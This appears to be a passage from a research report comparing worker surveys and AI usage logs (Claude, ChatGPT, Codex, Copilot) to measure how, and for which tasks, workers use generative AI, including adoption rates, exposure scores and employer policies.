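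Surveys of employees also tend to miss automation that the employer sets up. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, discusses "top-down automation" separately from "bottom-up experimentation". Employees who experiment with AI know they use it, but a clerk whose invoices now arrive already sorted and checked may truthfully answer that they don't use AI, although it has taken over part of their job.

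### Delegation in conversations with Claude

Anthropic has an AI model sort conversations into five types. Two of them count as automation:

- **Directive:** the user gives an instruction and Claude carries it out.
- **Feedback loop:** Claude does the task and the user responds with corrections, as in "edit this email" followed by "make it more casual".

The other three count as augmentation. In task iteration, the user and Claude refine the work together; in learning, the user wants to understand something; and in validation, the user has Claude check their work.

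Anthropic (2026) classed 52% of November 2025 conversations on Claude.ai, its chat product, as augmentation and 45% as automation. By February 2026 augmentation had risen to 53%, according to PPC Land, a trade publication. These are shares of conversations, not of workers, and they include conversations unrelated to work. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that 42% of the February conversations were personal and 12% were coursework, which leaves about 46% for work. Anywhere from none to nearly all of those work conversations could be classed as automation without changing the overall split.

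The split also depends on which product people use. Companies can build Claude into their own software through a programming interface, where a program often sends the requests instead of a person. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that 77% of business use through this interface showed automation patterns, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai. The automation share on the interface had fallen sharply by February 2026. By then much of the traffic came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which breaks a coding job into many small requests that Anthropic labels separately. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that companies were handing less work to Claude.

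People also delegate more in Claude Code than in chat, even when they want the same thing. Anthropic found in June that the median chat conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that did so had a single human prompt. Coding has been moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code. If people move the tasks they are happiest to delegate, the conversations left on Claude.ai will look more collaborative even as people delegate more overall.

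Data from Claude.ai appear to conflict with Gallup's survey. *AI Probably Won't Take Your Job — But Someone Using it Might* (Urwin, 2026) reports that people who signed up for Claude.ai at least six months earlier delegate less than newer users: 29.4% of their conversations are directive, compared with 38.1% for newer users. In Gallup's survey, frequent users are more likely to automate. Two differences between the measures may help to explain this. Someone can have used Claude for a long time without using it often, and Gallup counts people who automate, while the Claude.ai figures count conversations. A manager with one automated report and 40 long discussions with Claude would tick automation in Gallup's survey, but 40 of their 41 conversations would count as augmentation.

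Urwin's article also mixes up the meanings of automation. Its summary describes experienced users as more successful "at automating tasks", but Anthropic found that they were more successful in their conversations generally and delegated less.

### Copilots and workflow agents at a laboratory

For *Generative AI Uses and Risks for Knowledge Workers in a Science Organization*, researchers surveyed 66 employees at Argonne National Laboratory between April and June 2024 and interviewed 22 of them by July. About half worked in science and half in operations, which includes IT, safety and administration. The researchers distinguish copilots, which work with the user in conversation, from workflow agents, which carry out complex tasks mostly on their own. Participants rarely used the word "copilot" themselves.

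In their written answers, 27% of respondents mentioned automating a workflow, with equal numbers from science and operations. This figure combines current and hoped-for uses, so fewer than 27% may have automated anything. Among operations staff, only the more technical employees had tested agents.

A safety expert wanted to automate the morning checks on a laboratory's instruments, which depended on software with input formats from the 1960s. He built an application where he could choose a chemical element and some settings and click "run". An LLM then wrote the program that operated the old software. He had no training in software engineering, but with an LLM's help he got the application working in a couple of days.

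A data scientist used an LLM to turn ordinary language into code for analysing images, because his own script had more than 20 settings and he kept forgetting their names. The LLM's knowledge of his techniques wasn't detailed enough, so he gave it written notes on what he had learned from past analyses. He said the system was still limited to "narrow environments".

In both cases an expert had to set up the process, and a person still started it and looked at the result. The workers hoped for more automation. A manager in charge of upgrading a major experiment heard a daily safety talk about which teams were working where. He wanted an agent to turn the talk's slides into a chart of who had done what and when, then compare it with the original plan.

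Reliability was the main obstacle, and 44% of respondents raised it. The laboratory's own chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model in 2024, so we can learn little from the study about what agents can do now. The distinction between working alongside an AI system and handing it a workflow is less dated.

### From chat to agents

The best evidence on agents comes from OpenAI's records. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares ChatGPT with Codex, an agent that OpenAI released in April 2025 for programming and that people now also use for documents and data. All the researchers were OpenAI employees or paid contractors. The study covers everyone who used either product in the 28 days to 11 June 2026, and measures output in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model generates.

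| Type of account | Users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individual plans | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Business and enterprise plans | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

More than four in five people with company accounts hadn't used Codex. The token figures in the last column are high because a few people generate a great deal of text with it, not because most office workers had moved from chat to agents.

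The average user's Codex share can be much lower than Codex's share of all tokens. Suppose nine lawyers use only ChatGPT and generate 1,000 tokens each, while a tenth uses only Codex and generates 91,000. The average lawyer's Codex share is 10%, because nine have a share of 0% and one has 100%, but Codex accounts for 91% of the group's 100,000 tokens. The real figures show the same pattern. In companies outside OpenAI, Codex accounts for 26.8% of the average engineer's tokens and 88.3% of all engineers' tokens. For legal staff, the figures are 1.9% and 17.6%.

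People do not always use Codex as an agent. In the week before 11 June, 60.3% of Codex turns used at least one external tool, compared with 21.9% of ChatGPT turns. Someone can have an ordinary conversation in Codex, and ChatGPT can search the web or run code.

Saving instructions for reuse is probably the clearest sign of automation. Codex users can store a workflow as a "skill". Johnston and colleagues give recurring reports as an example, so the sales manager could write down once how to build the Monday report. The share of weekly Codex users who used any skill rose from 5.4% on 1 March to 26.6% on 11 June. These figures include skills that come with the product, such as image generation, so fewer people had saved a workflow of their own.

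Most of this work is still programming. In companies, developers remain the largest group of Codex users, although use among other workers is growing faster. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that OpenAI counted more than 5 million weekly users in June, and that data analysis was the fastest-growing task among knowledge workers, up 110% in a week. This suggests use is spreading to data analysis, but a task can double in a week and still be rare.

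Other workers could adopt automation quickly, judging by OpenAI's own staff. In January 2026, departments such as legal and recruiting generated almost none of their output with Codex. By early April the share was about 20%, and within another month it was about 75%. OpenAI was running training sessions at the time, and its employees could use Codex without limits. Better models probably helped, but other companies also had access to Codex and changed much less, so training, cost and permission seem to matter as well.

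Surveys that ask about agents directly mostly cover people who write code. In a JetBrains survey, 90% of professional developers said they use coding agents at least weekly. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), which surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026, found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research but only 20% had adopted coding agents. Many social scientists write code to analyse data, so neither a lack of suitable work nor unfamiliarity with chatbots fully explains the low figure. Both surveys come from companies that sell coding agents.

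### What workers want to hand over

Far more people want automation than report having it, including in IBM's 2024 survey, where it was the most common wish. Participants in IBM's two surveys wanted LLMs to do administrative chores, track purchase orders, give status updates on projects and answer meeting requests.

Anthropic found a similar wish in a survey of about 9,700 Claude users that began in April 2026. When asked what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years, just over half said they wanted AI to automate the tedious parts of their jobs. Over half also hoped to collaborate with AI on meaningful work, to have careers that still mattered or to see new kinds of jobs. The figures suggest that many people want to hand over some tasks and keep others, but they don't describe workers in general, because the respondents were regular Claude users and about 30% worked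 in computing or mathematics.

Anthropic linked these answers to records of how the same people used Claude. Those who delegated more were more optimistic about how AI would affect their pay and their chances of finding a job in the next year. This may be because people who already liked AI were more willing to delegate. The result changed little when Anthropic controlled for how long each person had used Claude, but length of use is only a rough measure of enthusiasm.

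Some IBM participants doubted that automation would save them much time. One said that having LLMs put together emails sounded great in theory, but that editing and tailoring them would take up most of the time saved. Another wanted help with analysing and presenting user research, though with the LLM "always in a passenger seat".

### Errors, liability and checking

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, interviewed 19 self-described LLM power users between April and July 2024 about what stopped them from automating more. It found most of them through technology forums and a data science group in the Netherlands. All of them used LLMs daily or almost daily, and many worked in data science or engineering, but most had no fully automated process and kept a person involved.

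They often mentioned errors as an obstacle. Some said that LLMs failed to help at least half the time, but that this did little harm because they noticed the failures quickly. The same errors would matter far more in an unattended process. A sales manager who sees a chatbot misread a column corrects it, but if a scheduled agent makes that mistake, the whole team gets the wrong figures.

Interviewees also worried about the consequences of a mistake, who would be liable for it, and executives who saw automation as risky. Yet they said colleagues and managers mostly encouraged or didn't mind their use of LLMs. An employer can reasonably welcome a chatbot that helps an employee write but refuse to let it send anything to customers.

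Two of the systems they had built show how the consequences of a mistake can affect the design. One collected details of church and charity events from newsletters and websites and had GPT write descriptions that appeared automatically on a website. A mistake there might send someone to an event on the wrong day.

The other was for an insurance company that received many claims after severe weather. Software transcribed each phone call as it happened, and GPT searched the company's policies for the relevant parts and helped to assess what the insurance might cover. The employee speaking to the customer received this information, along with where to find it in the documents, and could check the answer. This makes sense when a mistake could cost someone the money to repair their home.

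Keeping a person involved only helps if that person checks the LLM's work, and almost none of the interviewees had a systematic way of checking. One, who had moved into cybersecurity after losing a previous role, relied almost entirely on an LLM both to propose security checks and to validate them.

Models make fewer mistakes now than in 2024, but they also produce much more for people to check. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many employees now spend time on "meta-work", such as building tools that show what the agents are doing. Anthropic makes the agents and uses them far more than most companies, so few workers elsewhere will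 have this problem yet. A sales manager can read one automated report on Monday morning before it goes out, but would have to choose which to read if there were 30.

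## How many of the workers who do a task use AI for it

Lists of popular AI uses leave out people who do the same tasks without AI, such as the many sales managers who still write the Monday report themselves. Gallup publishes the share of AI users who write with AI, but that figure doesn't show how many people write at work without AI. Usage logs don't show this either, because they leave out non-users.

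The task adoption rate is the share of workers doing a task who use generative AI for it. Suppose 500 people at a firm write letters to customers and 150 of them use AI to do so, while 20 people prepare research reports and 12 of them use AI. Letters would rank far above reports on a list of uses, with 150 users against 12, but the task adoption rate is 30% for letters and 60% for reports.

Bick and colleagues found that directing an organisation's operations accounted for 4.1% of all the cases in which a US worker used AI for a task, more than any other task. Designing computer systems accounted for 2.0%, although 51.9% of the workers who did it used AI for it, compared with 33.5% of those who directed operations. Directing operations still accounted for more AI use because more people do it.

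### Ten tasks for each worker

The RPS couldn't ask everyone about every kind of work, because O*NET, the US government's database of jobs, lists 2,040 detailed work activities. Bick and colleagues therefore used each worker's occupation to choose the questions, in four waves of about 5,000 people between August 2025 and May 2026. The survey had three steps:

1. Workers typed in their job title, and the survey suggested matches from more than 40,000 titles. About 40% chose one. The others saw the five occupations that an algorithm considered most likely. About 4% of all workers said none of the five fitted, and the researchers dropped them.
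2. The survey listed the ten activities that matter most in that occupation according to O*NET, and workers ticked those they did themselves. They ticked 4.7 on average.
3. Workers who had said they used generative AI for their job then answered "For which of these activities do you regularly use Generative AI?"

The word "regularly" lowers the rates, because someone who tried AI once on a budget should leave that task blank. Because the list is limited to ten tasks, a nurse manager who uses ChatGPT only for emails counts as an AI user in the occupation figures but may find no task to tick. Bick and colleagues accept that the method leaves out much work, though the mix of tasks it covers is close to the mix in the whole economy.

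The rankings were fairly stable from one wave to the next, with correlations of about 0.75 for tasks and 0.8 for occupations, where 1 is a perfect match. Individual figures are less certain because the published tables include any task with at least 20 answers. If 60% of 20 respondents said yes, the margin of error would be more than 20 percentage points either way. Even if one worker in ten used AI for a task, a random sample of 20 would include no users about 12% of the time, so a reported rate of zero doesn't necessarily mean that nobody uses AI for that task.

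### Wide but shallow adoption

The table lists some of the rates, each with the nearest category from the IBM scheme. The rows cover both detailed activities and slightly broader groups of activities.

| Task | Workers doing it who use generative AI for it | Nearest IBM category |
|---|---|---|
| Read documents to gather technical information | 61.3% | Information |
| Prepare research reports | 60.7% | Creation |
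| Analyse data to identify trends or relationships | 57.5% | Information |
| Develop marketing plans or strategies | 55.0% | Creation |
| Research laws, precedents or other legal data | 50.1% | Information |
| Resolve personnel or operational problems | 40.3% | Advice (guidance) |
| Check materials or documents for accuracy or compliance | 7.9% | Advice (validation) |
| Record service or repair activities | 0.0% | Creation |

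The low figure for checking documents is surprising because validation was one of the uses that IBM's employees most wanted in 2024. Workers who check documents may have to follow rules about who signs them off, and a missed error can be expensive. The zero for repair records is more surprising, since an LLM could easily turn a mechanic's notes into a record. Perhaps typing the notes would take the mechanic as long as writing the record.

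Bick and colleagues call generative AI use "widespread but shallow". The share of workers who use it is at least a fifth in more than 80% of occupations and for more than 40% of tasks. But the share is above half in only about 40% of occupations and for fewer than 3% of tasks, and it doesn't exceed 70% for any task.

Some occupations have much higher rates than any task. The figure is 87.3% for computer and information research scientists, 80.4% for public relations specialists and 79.7% for both chief executives and personal financial advisers. This is possible because colleagues use AI for different parts of the same job. Suppose everyone in an occupation does five tasks and 40% use AI for each. If the same people use it for all five, the occupation's rate is 40%. If each person's choice for one task has nothing to do with their choice for the next, the share who use it for at least one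 is:

1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92, or 92%.

Most real occupations probably fall between these extremes, so even if 80% of financial advisers use AI, most of them may do any given task without it.

### From adoption to productivity

Economists want these rates because AI can only raise output where people use it. Bick and colleagues set out the connection in a simple formula:

productivity gain = Σ (task's share of work × adoption rate × gain for those who use AI)

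The Σ means you calculate the product for each task and add the results. The example below uses invented numbers for an office with three tasks.

| Task | Share of work | Adoption rate | Gain for users | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing reports | 20% | 60% | 25% | 3.0% |
| Meeting clients | 50% | 10% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Checking records | 30% | 10% | 40% | 1.2% |
| Total | 100% | | | 4.45% |

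AI helps most with checking records, but few people use it for that, so report writing contributes more to the total. If 60% of the workers who check records used AI for it, that task would contribute 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 7.2%, and the total would more than double to 10.45%. Doubling the gain from report writing, for instance with a better model, would raise the total only to 7.45%.

The RPS supplies the first two numbers for each task, but it counts the people who do a task, not the hours they spend on it. So a manager who writes one report a year counts the same as an analyst who writes one a day. The third number has to come from experiments or workers' own estimates of the time they save.

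The formula also gives every user the same gain, so it probably overstates future growth. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a study of Danish workers, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) point out that people who expect to gain most tend to adopt first, so a campaign to recruit new users will tend to bring in people who benefit less. In the invented office, the clerks who don't yet use AI to check records may be those whose records are hardest to check.

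Higher productivity may not raise workers' pay either. Humlum and Vestergaard compared users of AI chatbots with similar non-users in Danish government records up to December 2024. They ruled out average effects larger than 2% on earnings or recorded hours. This doesn't directly test the formula, because employers may keep the productivity gains and users may overestimate them.

### Predicted use and actual use

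Before anyone had measured task adoption, researchers predicted it with exposure scores, which estimate how much AI could help with a task or occupation. Eloundou and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model as capable as GPT-4 could at least halve the time a task takes. They produced three versions of their score, each assuming more capable AI than the last. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) compared the abilities an occupation requires with the abilities AI had already shown.

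Bick and colleagues compared six scores with actual use. The table shows how much of the variation in adoption rates each score explains, where 100% would be a perfect prediction.

| What the score measures | Across occupations | Across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Match between abilities needed and AI's abilities | 53% | – |
| Whether AI could halve the time, most capable AI assumed | 50% | 44% |
| Whether AI could halve the time, middle version | 40% | 34% |
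| Whether AI could halve the time, least capable AI assumed | 5% | 7% |
| Overlap between job tasks and patented inventions | 23% | – |
| Suitability for machine learning, from 2018 | Under 1% | – |

The best scores are useful for ranking occupations, but they leave half of the differences unexplained. Bick and colleagues predicted a rate for each occupation using the version of the halved-time score that assumes the most capable AI, then looked for the widest gaps between the predicted and actual rates.

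| Occupation | Predicted rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54.0% | 7.6% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61.0% | 16.8% |
| Bank tellers | 51.8% | 18.1% |
| Customer service representatives | 61.0% | 30.1% |
| Data entry keyers | 56.1% | 26.7% |
| Chief executives | 52.4% | 79.7% |
| Special education teachers | 38.6% | 70.9% |
| Construction equipment operators | 19.5% | 60.7% |

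Clerical workers use AI far less than the scores predict. Bick and colleagues suggest this is because these workers handle confidential records, follow fixed procedures, may have weaker technical skills and gain little by working faster. Chief executives and teachers have more freedom to decide how they do their work. These explanations are plausible, but the survey doesn't test them.

Two other factors seem likely to explain part of the clerical gap. Clerks may overlook AI built into their office software. The survey's questions about using AI at work also go only to people with a job, so it can't record enquiries that a company's chatbot now answers without a clerk.

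The figure for construction equipment operators looks too high. Random error alone is unlikely to produce a 41-point gap, but operators who answer online questionnaires for money may be unusually comfortable with technology. Searching hundreds of occupations for the widest gaps also tends to pick out the least reliable figures.

*Beyond Exposure* (Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues, 2026) found that exposure alone accounted for only 14% of the differences in AI use between German occupations. The paper's own index, which also includes the cost of using AI and how productive workers are relative to their pay, accounted for almost 60%. For example, AI might be able to do half of a bookkeeper's work, but an employer has little reason to use it if the bookkeeper does that work well and cheaply and the software is expensive to set up. Economists call this comparative advantage. Predictions from the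 index differ substantially from those based on exposure alone for about 30% of workers.

The index fits better partly because Lindenlaub and colleagues inferred the cost of using AI for each task from where people actually use it, so the index already contains information about the adoption it then explains. The better fit supports the argument that costs matter, but it is weaker evidence that the index would predict use in a new country or a later year.

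The 14% also isn't directly comparable with the American figures. It comes from the DiWaBe survey, which covered nearly 10,000 employees between July and December 2024 (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026, *Low Barriers, High Stakes*). Its definition of AI was programs and machines that do what would normally require human intelligence, and its questions covered voice assistants, diagnostic software and collaborative robots as well as text tools. Scores for language models can't be expected to predict which employees work with robots.

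### Workers who do the same task

Exposure scores are much worse at predicting which individuals use AI. In the RPS, a worker's occupation explains about 18% of the variation in who uses AI, and the best scores explain less than 9%. Low percentages are normal when the outcome is yes or no. If half of all workers were in occupations where 20% use AI and the other half in occupations where 70% do, occupation would explain only about 25% of the variation, despite the large difference in use. So occupation matters more than the 18% suggests, but it still leaves much of the variation unexplained.

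Bick and colleagues tested how well other factors predict whether a worker uses AI for a task, using 55,634 pairs of a worker and a task that the worker did. They measured this by adjusted R², the share of variation in AI use that the factors explain, corrected for the number of factors.

| What goes into the prediction | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|
| The task | 0.112 |
| The task, plus age, sex, race and education | 0.127 |
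| The task, plus a separate term for each individual | 0.440 |

The task alone explains 11% of the variation in whether workers use AI for it, and adding the individual worker raises this to 44%. For example, people's use of AI in the rest of their work predicts whether they use it to prepare research reports better than the task itself does.

Part of this jump comes from the survey's design. Workers who said they didn't use AI for their job never saw the question about individual tasks, so they count as non-users for all of them, and the term for each individual predicts all of those values correctly. The 44% therefore reflects both the divide between people who use AI at work and people who don't, and differences in how widely users apply it.

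Besides personality and skill, the term for each individual includes the person's occupation, their employer, any workplace ban on ChatGPT, and any habit of ticking many boxes on surveys.

Age, sex, race and education add little, which may seem to contradict the first Danish survey. For *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) surveyed 18,000 workers between November 2023 and January 2024 in 11 occupations where ChatGPT could plausibly help, such as accountancy, journalism, law and teaching. Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT for work. The gap was still 12 points between colleagues at the same workplace with similar tasks.

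Both findings can be true. When about 40% of people use a tool, a 16-point gap between two groups of equal size explains less than 3% of the variation between individuals. The gap is a serious inequality between men and women, but gender is a poor predictor of whether a particular person uses ChatGPT.

### Does experience carry over?

Bick and colleagues think learning explains some of the differences between individuals. Someone who has worked out how to write a good prompt for a marketing plan needs less time to try using AI to prepare a budget. But people who like new technology will start earlier and use AI for more things, which would produce the same pattern without any learning. The researchers tested the idea in three ways.

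Workers who had already used generative AI six months earlier used it for 0.43 more tasks than newer users with the same occupation and number of tasks, or about 9% of the average worker's 4.7 tasks. Early users were probably keener to begin with, so this comparison can't separate the effect of learning from that of enthusiasm.

The second test tries to rule out enthusiasm for AI as the explanation by looking at a worker's other tasks. Two office managers might both schedule meetings, but one also prepares research reports, for which most people use AI, while the other keeps repair records, for which hardly anyone does. If the first is more likely to use AI for scheduling, the likely reason is experience gained on the reports. Bick and colleagues calculated how often everyone else used AI for each worker's other tasks, and used this to estimate the effect of that experience. When the share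 of a worker's other tasks done with AI was 10 percentage points higher, the chance of using it for a given task was 5.4 to 7.0 points higher.

This only works if keen users don't end up in jobs with different tasks. The 5.4-point estimate compares people within broad occupational groups such as management, which includes both chief executives and restaurant managers. Comparing people within detailed occupations lowered the estimate to 1.3 points, with a margin of error of nearly 7 points either way. People in the same detailed occupation have such similar tasks that there is too little difference to measure. The stricter comparison therefore neither confirms nor refutes the learning explanation, and the main result depends on the looser one.

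In the third test, Bick and colleagues looked at whether using AI at work makes people use it outside work. By the same method, people who used it for their job were about 50 points more likely to use it outside work. This estimate also compares people within broad groups, so it has the same weakness. All three results fit the learning explanation, but Bick and colleagues say none is decisive.

In an experiment within the first Danish survey, Humlum and Vestergaard told a random group of workers how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save on their tasks. This changed the workers' beliefs, and the change was still there two weeks later, but their use of ChatGPT was no different from that of workers who weren't told. Even among workers who had used ChatGPT before and thought it could halve the time for a task, only 36% planned to use it for that task in the next two weeks.

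Workers who didn't plan to use ChatGPT despite expecting large savings most often said that they needed training (42%) or that their employer restricted its use (36%). Fewer than 9% mentioned fear of losing their job or becoming dependent on the technology. The need for training was less common among people who had already tried ChatGPT, which fits the learning explanation. Employer restrictions don't fit it, because a worker's experience with ChatGPT doesn't remove them.

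### What employers change

In the second Danish survey, in late 2024, about 43% of 25,000 workers in the same 11 occupations said their employer encouraged chatbot use, and only 6% said their employer prohibited it.

| What the employer does | Have used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Provides a company chatbot only | 57% |
| Provides training only | 69% |
| Encourages use only | 76% |
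| All three | 93% |

Daily use of AI was 28% where the employer encouraged it, provided a company chatbot and offered training, and 7% where the employer did none of these. Encouragement costs almost nothing, and was linked with more use than either a company chatbot or training alone.

Humlum and Vestergaard don't claim that employers caused these differences. A company might encourage chatbots because its staff already use them, and enthusiastic staff are more likely to have noticed a policy. But the pattern remained when they compared firms of similar size, age and productivity, and when they used colleagues' reports of the policy instead of each worker's own. Firm characteristics such as size and age explained almost none of the differences in which employers encouraged use, so accountants doing similar work at similar firms often had very different instructions.

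A worker whose employer encourages AI will probably use it for several tasks, and in the RPS data this looks like a trait of the worker. Some of the American jump from 11% to 44% may therefore be due to employers, but we can't tell how much because the RPS doesn't link colleagues at the same firm.

Arntz and colleagues report that 64% of employees in Germany used some form of AI at work, but only 20% did so often. Only about a third of users said their employer had introduced their main tool. Of that third, 45% used AI often or always, compared with 23% of users who had found their own tool. They conclude that tools from employers increase how often people use AI but not how many people use it.

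However, the two studies measure different things. A worker whose manager recommends the free version of ChatGPT counts as having found the tool without the employer in the German study but as encouraged in the Danish one. The Danish category closest to the German measure is employers that only provide a chatbot, and it shows the smallest increase in users.

Employers' initiatives are also linked to new kinds of work. About 8% of Danish chatbot users whose employer had no initiatives had taken on new tasks because of chatbots, compared with about 17% of those whose employer did. Roughly a third of the new AI-related work was checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and a quarter was fitting the tools into existing work. The productivity formula leaves out this new work because it covers only tasks that people already did.

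AI creates work for some people who don't use it. Of the Danish teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported extra work because of chatbots, mostly from monitoring and responding to their students' use of AI.

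## What usage logs show that surveys miss, and the reverse

The RPS asks each worker about at most ten tasks, so it can't record requests that fall outside them. Companies that run AI products have records of everything people type into them, including small requests a worker might not think to mention. But the records contain nothing about people who don't use the product, and usually nothing about the user's job.

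### How a log study works

Researchers take a random sample of messages or conversations, have an AI model give each one a label from a fixed list, and count the share with each label. *How People Use ChatGPT*, the 2025 working paper by OpenAI's economists and David Deming, is based on 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. To protect users' privacy, the researchers didn't read the messages, so the results depend on the model's labels.

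The model receives the ten messages before the one it labels, because a message like "make it shorter" could refer to a press release or a love letter. It also labels each message as work-related or not. Ma and colleagues gave their model "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of a work message and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of a non-work message.

Many messages don't show clearly whether they are for work. Someone who asks how to add up a spreadsheet column could be preparing a company's accounts or planning a wedding, and OpenAI's model had no information about the user's occupation. Emails tend to contain clues, such as a client's name, whereas short factual questions often don't. The model may therefore classify work-related writing correctly more often than work-related searches, which would exaggerate writing's share of work messages.

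A blog post that shares its title with OpenAI's paper, *How People Use ChatGPT*, criticises OpenAI's team for checking the model's labels against human judgement on only 149 conversations. The human judges often disagreed with each other about the topic, with an agreement score of only 0.46 (1 would be perfect). Mistakes on single messages matter little if they cancel out over a large sample, but they won't cancel out if the model favours the same label whenever a message is ambiguous.

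### What people send to ChatGPT and Copilot

In mid-2025, about 27% of ChatGPT messages were related to work. *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025), a blog post summarising the working paper, reports that writing made up about 40% of these messages and practical guidance 24%. Technical help, including programming, had fallen from 18% to about 10%. Practical guidance covers teaching, how-to advice and ideas, so it spans three of the IBM categories.

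Logs can also separate writing from editing, which Gallup combines in one category. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, more than half of the messages classed as writing asked ChatGPT to edit, critique or translate text that the user had supplied. That count includes personal messages, and editing may take more messages than drafting because people often revise a text in several rounds. Even so, this is good evidence that much "writing with AI" starts from something a person has already written.

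Microsoft has similar records for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook and its other office software. Microsoft's *AI in the Enterprise* classifies 175,274 messages that users sent to Copilot's chat window in one week of February 2026. It estimates that between 82% and 89% of this chat use is for work. Requests to find information or refine existing content made up almost 60% of the messages. Editing text alone accounted for nearly a quarter, general information questions for about 10%, and data analysis for 1.5%.

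Microsoft's 1.5% is a share of messages, while Gallup's 18% is the share of AI users who said they use AI for data science or analytics, so both figures can be right.

The mix of requests varies between occupations. The table shows what share of each group's messages to Copilot had each purpose.

| Occupational group | Refining content | Asking for information | Programming help |
|---|---|---|---|
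| Marketing and advertising | 35% | 26% | 2% |
| Human resources and administration | 31% | 28% | 5% |
| Engineering and architecture | 19% | 39% | 10% |
| Software development and IT | 17% | 37% | 20% |

Roughly a third of the information seeking was about the user's own company. Copilot can search an organisation's files, emails and meeting transcripts, which is the kind of access IBM's employees were hoping for in 2023.

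The sample covers only the chat window. If a manager clicks a button in Outlook to summarise an email thread, the request isn't in the data, so the low share for summarising (3% or 4% in most occupational groups) probably understates how often people do it. Microsoft also left out educational institutions and customers whose data has to stay in the EU.

In a separate sample, the researchers found that requests for information fell from 38% to 33% of messages between June and September 2025, while refining content rose from under 22% to 28.5%. They read this as a shift away from using chat as a search engine, but point out that people may not be asking for information any less. If total messages grew by more than about 15% over those months (38 ÷ 33 ≈ 1.15), people asked for information more often than before. Microsoft sells Copilot, and the article presents tasks people rarely use it for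 as room for growth, although people may avoid it for some of those tasks because it does them badly.

### ChatGPT inside companies

OpenAI's study of company accounts, *How Organizations Use AI* (August 2026), counts both users and messages. To classify tasks, it uses 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations, all from the week six months after each organisation adopted ChatGPT Enterprise. A model gave each message one of 60 labels.

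More than half of the people active that week used ChatGPT at least once for documentation or technical writing, and nearly half used it for technical digital work. Large shares also asked for overviews of a topic, business research, or help with legal and financial questions, though these requests accounted for few messages.

"Technical digital work" seems to refer to a label in the group "how to and procedural guidance", not to coding, which has four labels of its own. Asking how to connect a printer to the office network would probably count. The list has no label for editing, so requests to polish a report and to write one probably both count as documentation. The data therefore can't show how many people at these companies draft with ChatGPT and how many only edit.

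A ranking by message count also gives more weight to the work of junior staff. Early-career staff and trainees sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at the same firm, while managers and executives sent fewer.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that its product is useful for many kinds of work. Three of the five researchers work there, and the other two, both academics, were paid contractors on the study. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because the messages are private, though the researchers publish the full list of labels and state the main limits of their data.

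The data cover only the paid company workspace, so they leave out personal accounts, other companies' products and tools a firm has built itself. A programmer who writes code with Claude and emails with ChatGPT appears in the data as someone who only writes emails.

The data also leave out employees who don't use ChatGPT. At the average firm, engineers and other technical staff made up about 11% of active users, but the researchers can't calculate what share of technical staff use it because they don't know how many each firm employs. The firms aren't typical either. Among US public companies, the median ChatGPT Enterprise customer had 2,934 employees in 2024, compared with a median of 424 at other companies.

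### One office, three rankings

Suppose an office has 100 employees, and 40 of them used AI last week, a few for more than one task. The table shows three of the office's tasks.

| | Emails | Code | Contract checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who do the task | 90 | 20 | 5 |
| People who use AI for it | 30 | 10 | 4 |
| Messages sent by each of them | 2 | 30 | 10 |
| Total messages | 60 | 300 | 40 |
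| **Share of the 40 AI users** | **75%** | 25% | 10% |
| **Share of the 400 messages** | 15% | **75%** | 10% |
| **Share of people doing the task who use AI** | 33% | 50% | **80%** |

Emails rank first by number of users, the kind of figure Gallup publishes. Code ranks first by number of messages, which log studies usually publish, though a company can also count its own users. Contract checks rank first by the share of people doing a task who use AI for it, the kind of figure the RPS publishes.

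All three are useful. A manager planning a training course would want the last row, because it shows that 60 people still write emails without AI. Someone estimating the office's computing bill would want the figure for messages.

Bick and colleagues express the link between them as a formula:

messages about a task = people who do the task × share who use AI for it × messages each of them sends

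The number of messages about a task is the number of people who do it, times the share of them who use AI for it, times the number of messages each user sends. For code, this is 20 × 0.5 × 30 = 300. Logs usually contain only the total, so they don't show which of the three factors made it high. Bick and colleagues use each task's share of work in the whole economy instead of the number of people, but their version has the same problem.

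A task's share of messages can also change when nothing about the task has changed. If the ten programmers move to a separate coding agent, their 300 messages disappear from the chatbot's records. Emails then rise from 15% to 60% of the remaining 100 messages, although nobody has sent more requests about them. Microsoft's researchers suggest, but haven't confirmed, that programming's share of Copilot chats might be falling because people are using specialised coding tools. The same shift could explain part of the fall in technical help on ChatGPT. A survey about AI of any kind would still count the programmers who switched.

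### Where the survey and the logs disagree

To compare the RPS with logs, Bick and colleagues counted every case in which a worker used AI for a task and calculated each task's share of the total. They compared the shares for 332 tasks with ChatGPT data that OpenAI released in February 2026, Claude data that Anthropic released in March 2025, and Copilot data from a 2025 Microsoft study.

The usage logs correlated weakly with the survey, at 0.11 for ChatGPT, 0.34 for Claude and 0.10 for Copilot. The correlations between the logs were also low, at 0.38 for ChatGPT and Claude, 0.26 for ChatGPT and Copilot, and 0.08 for Claude and Copilot.

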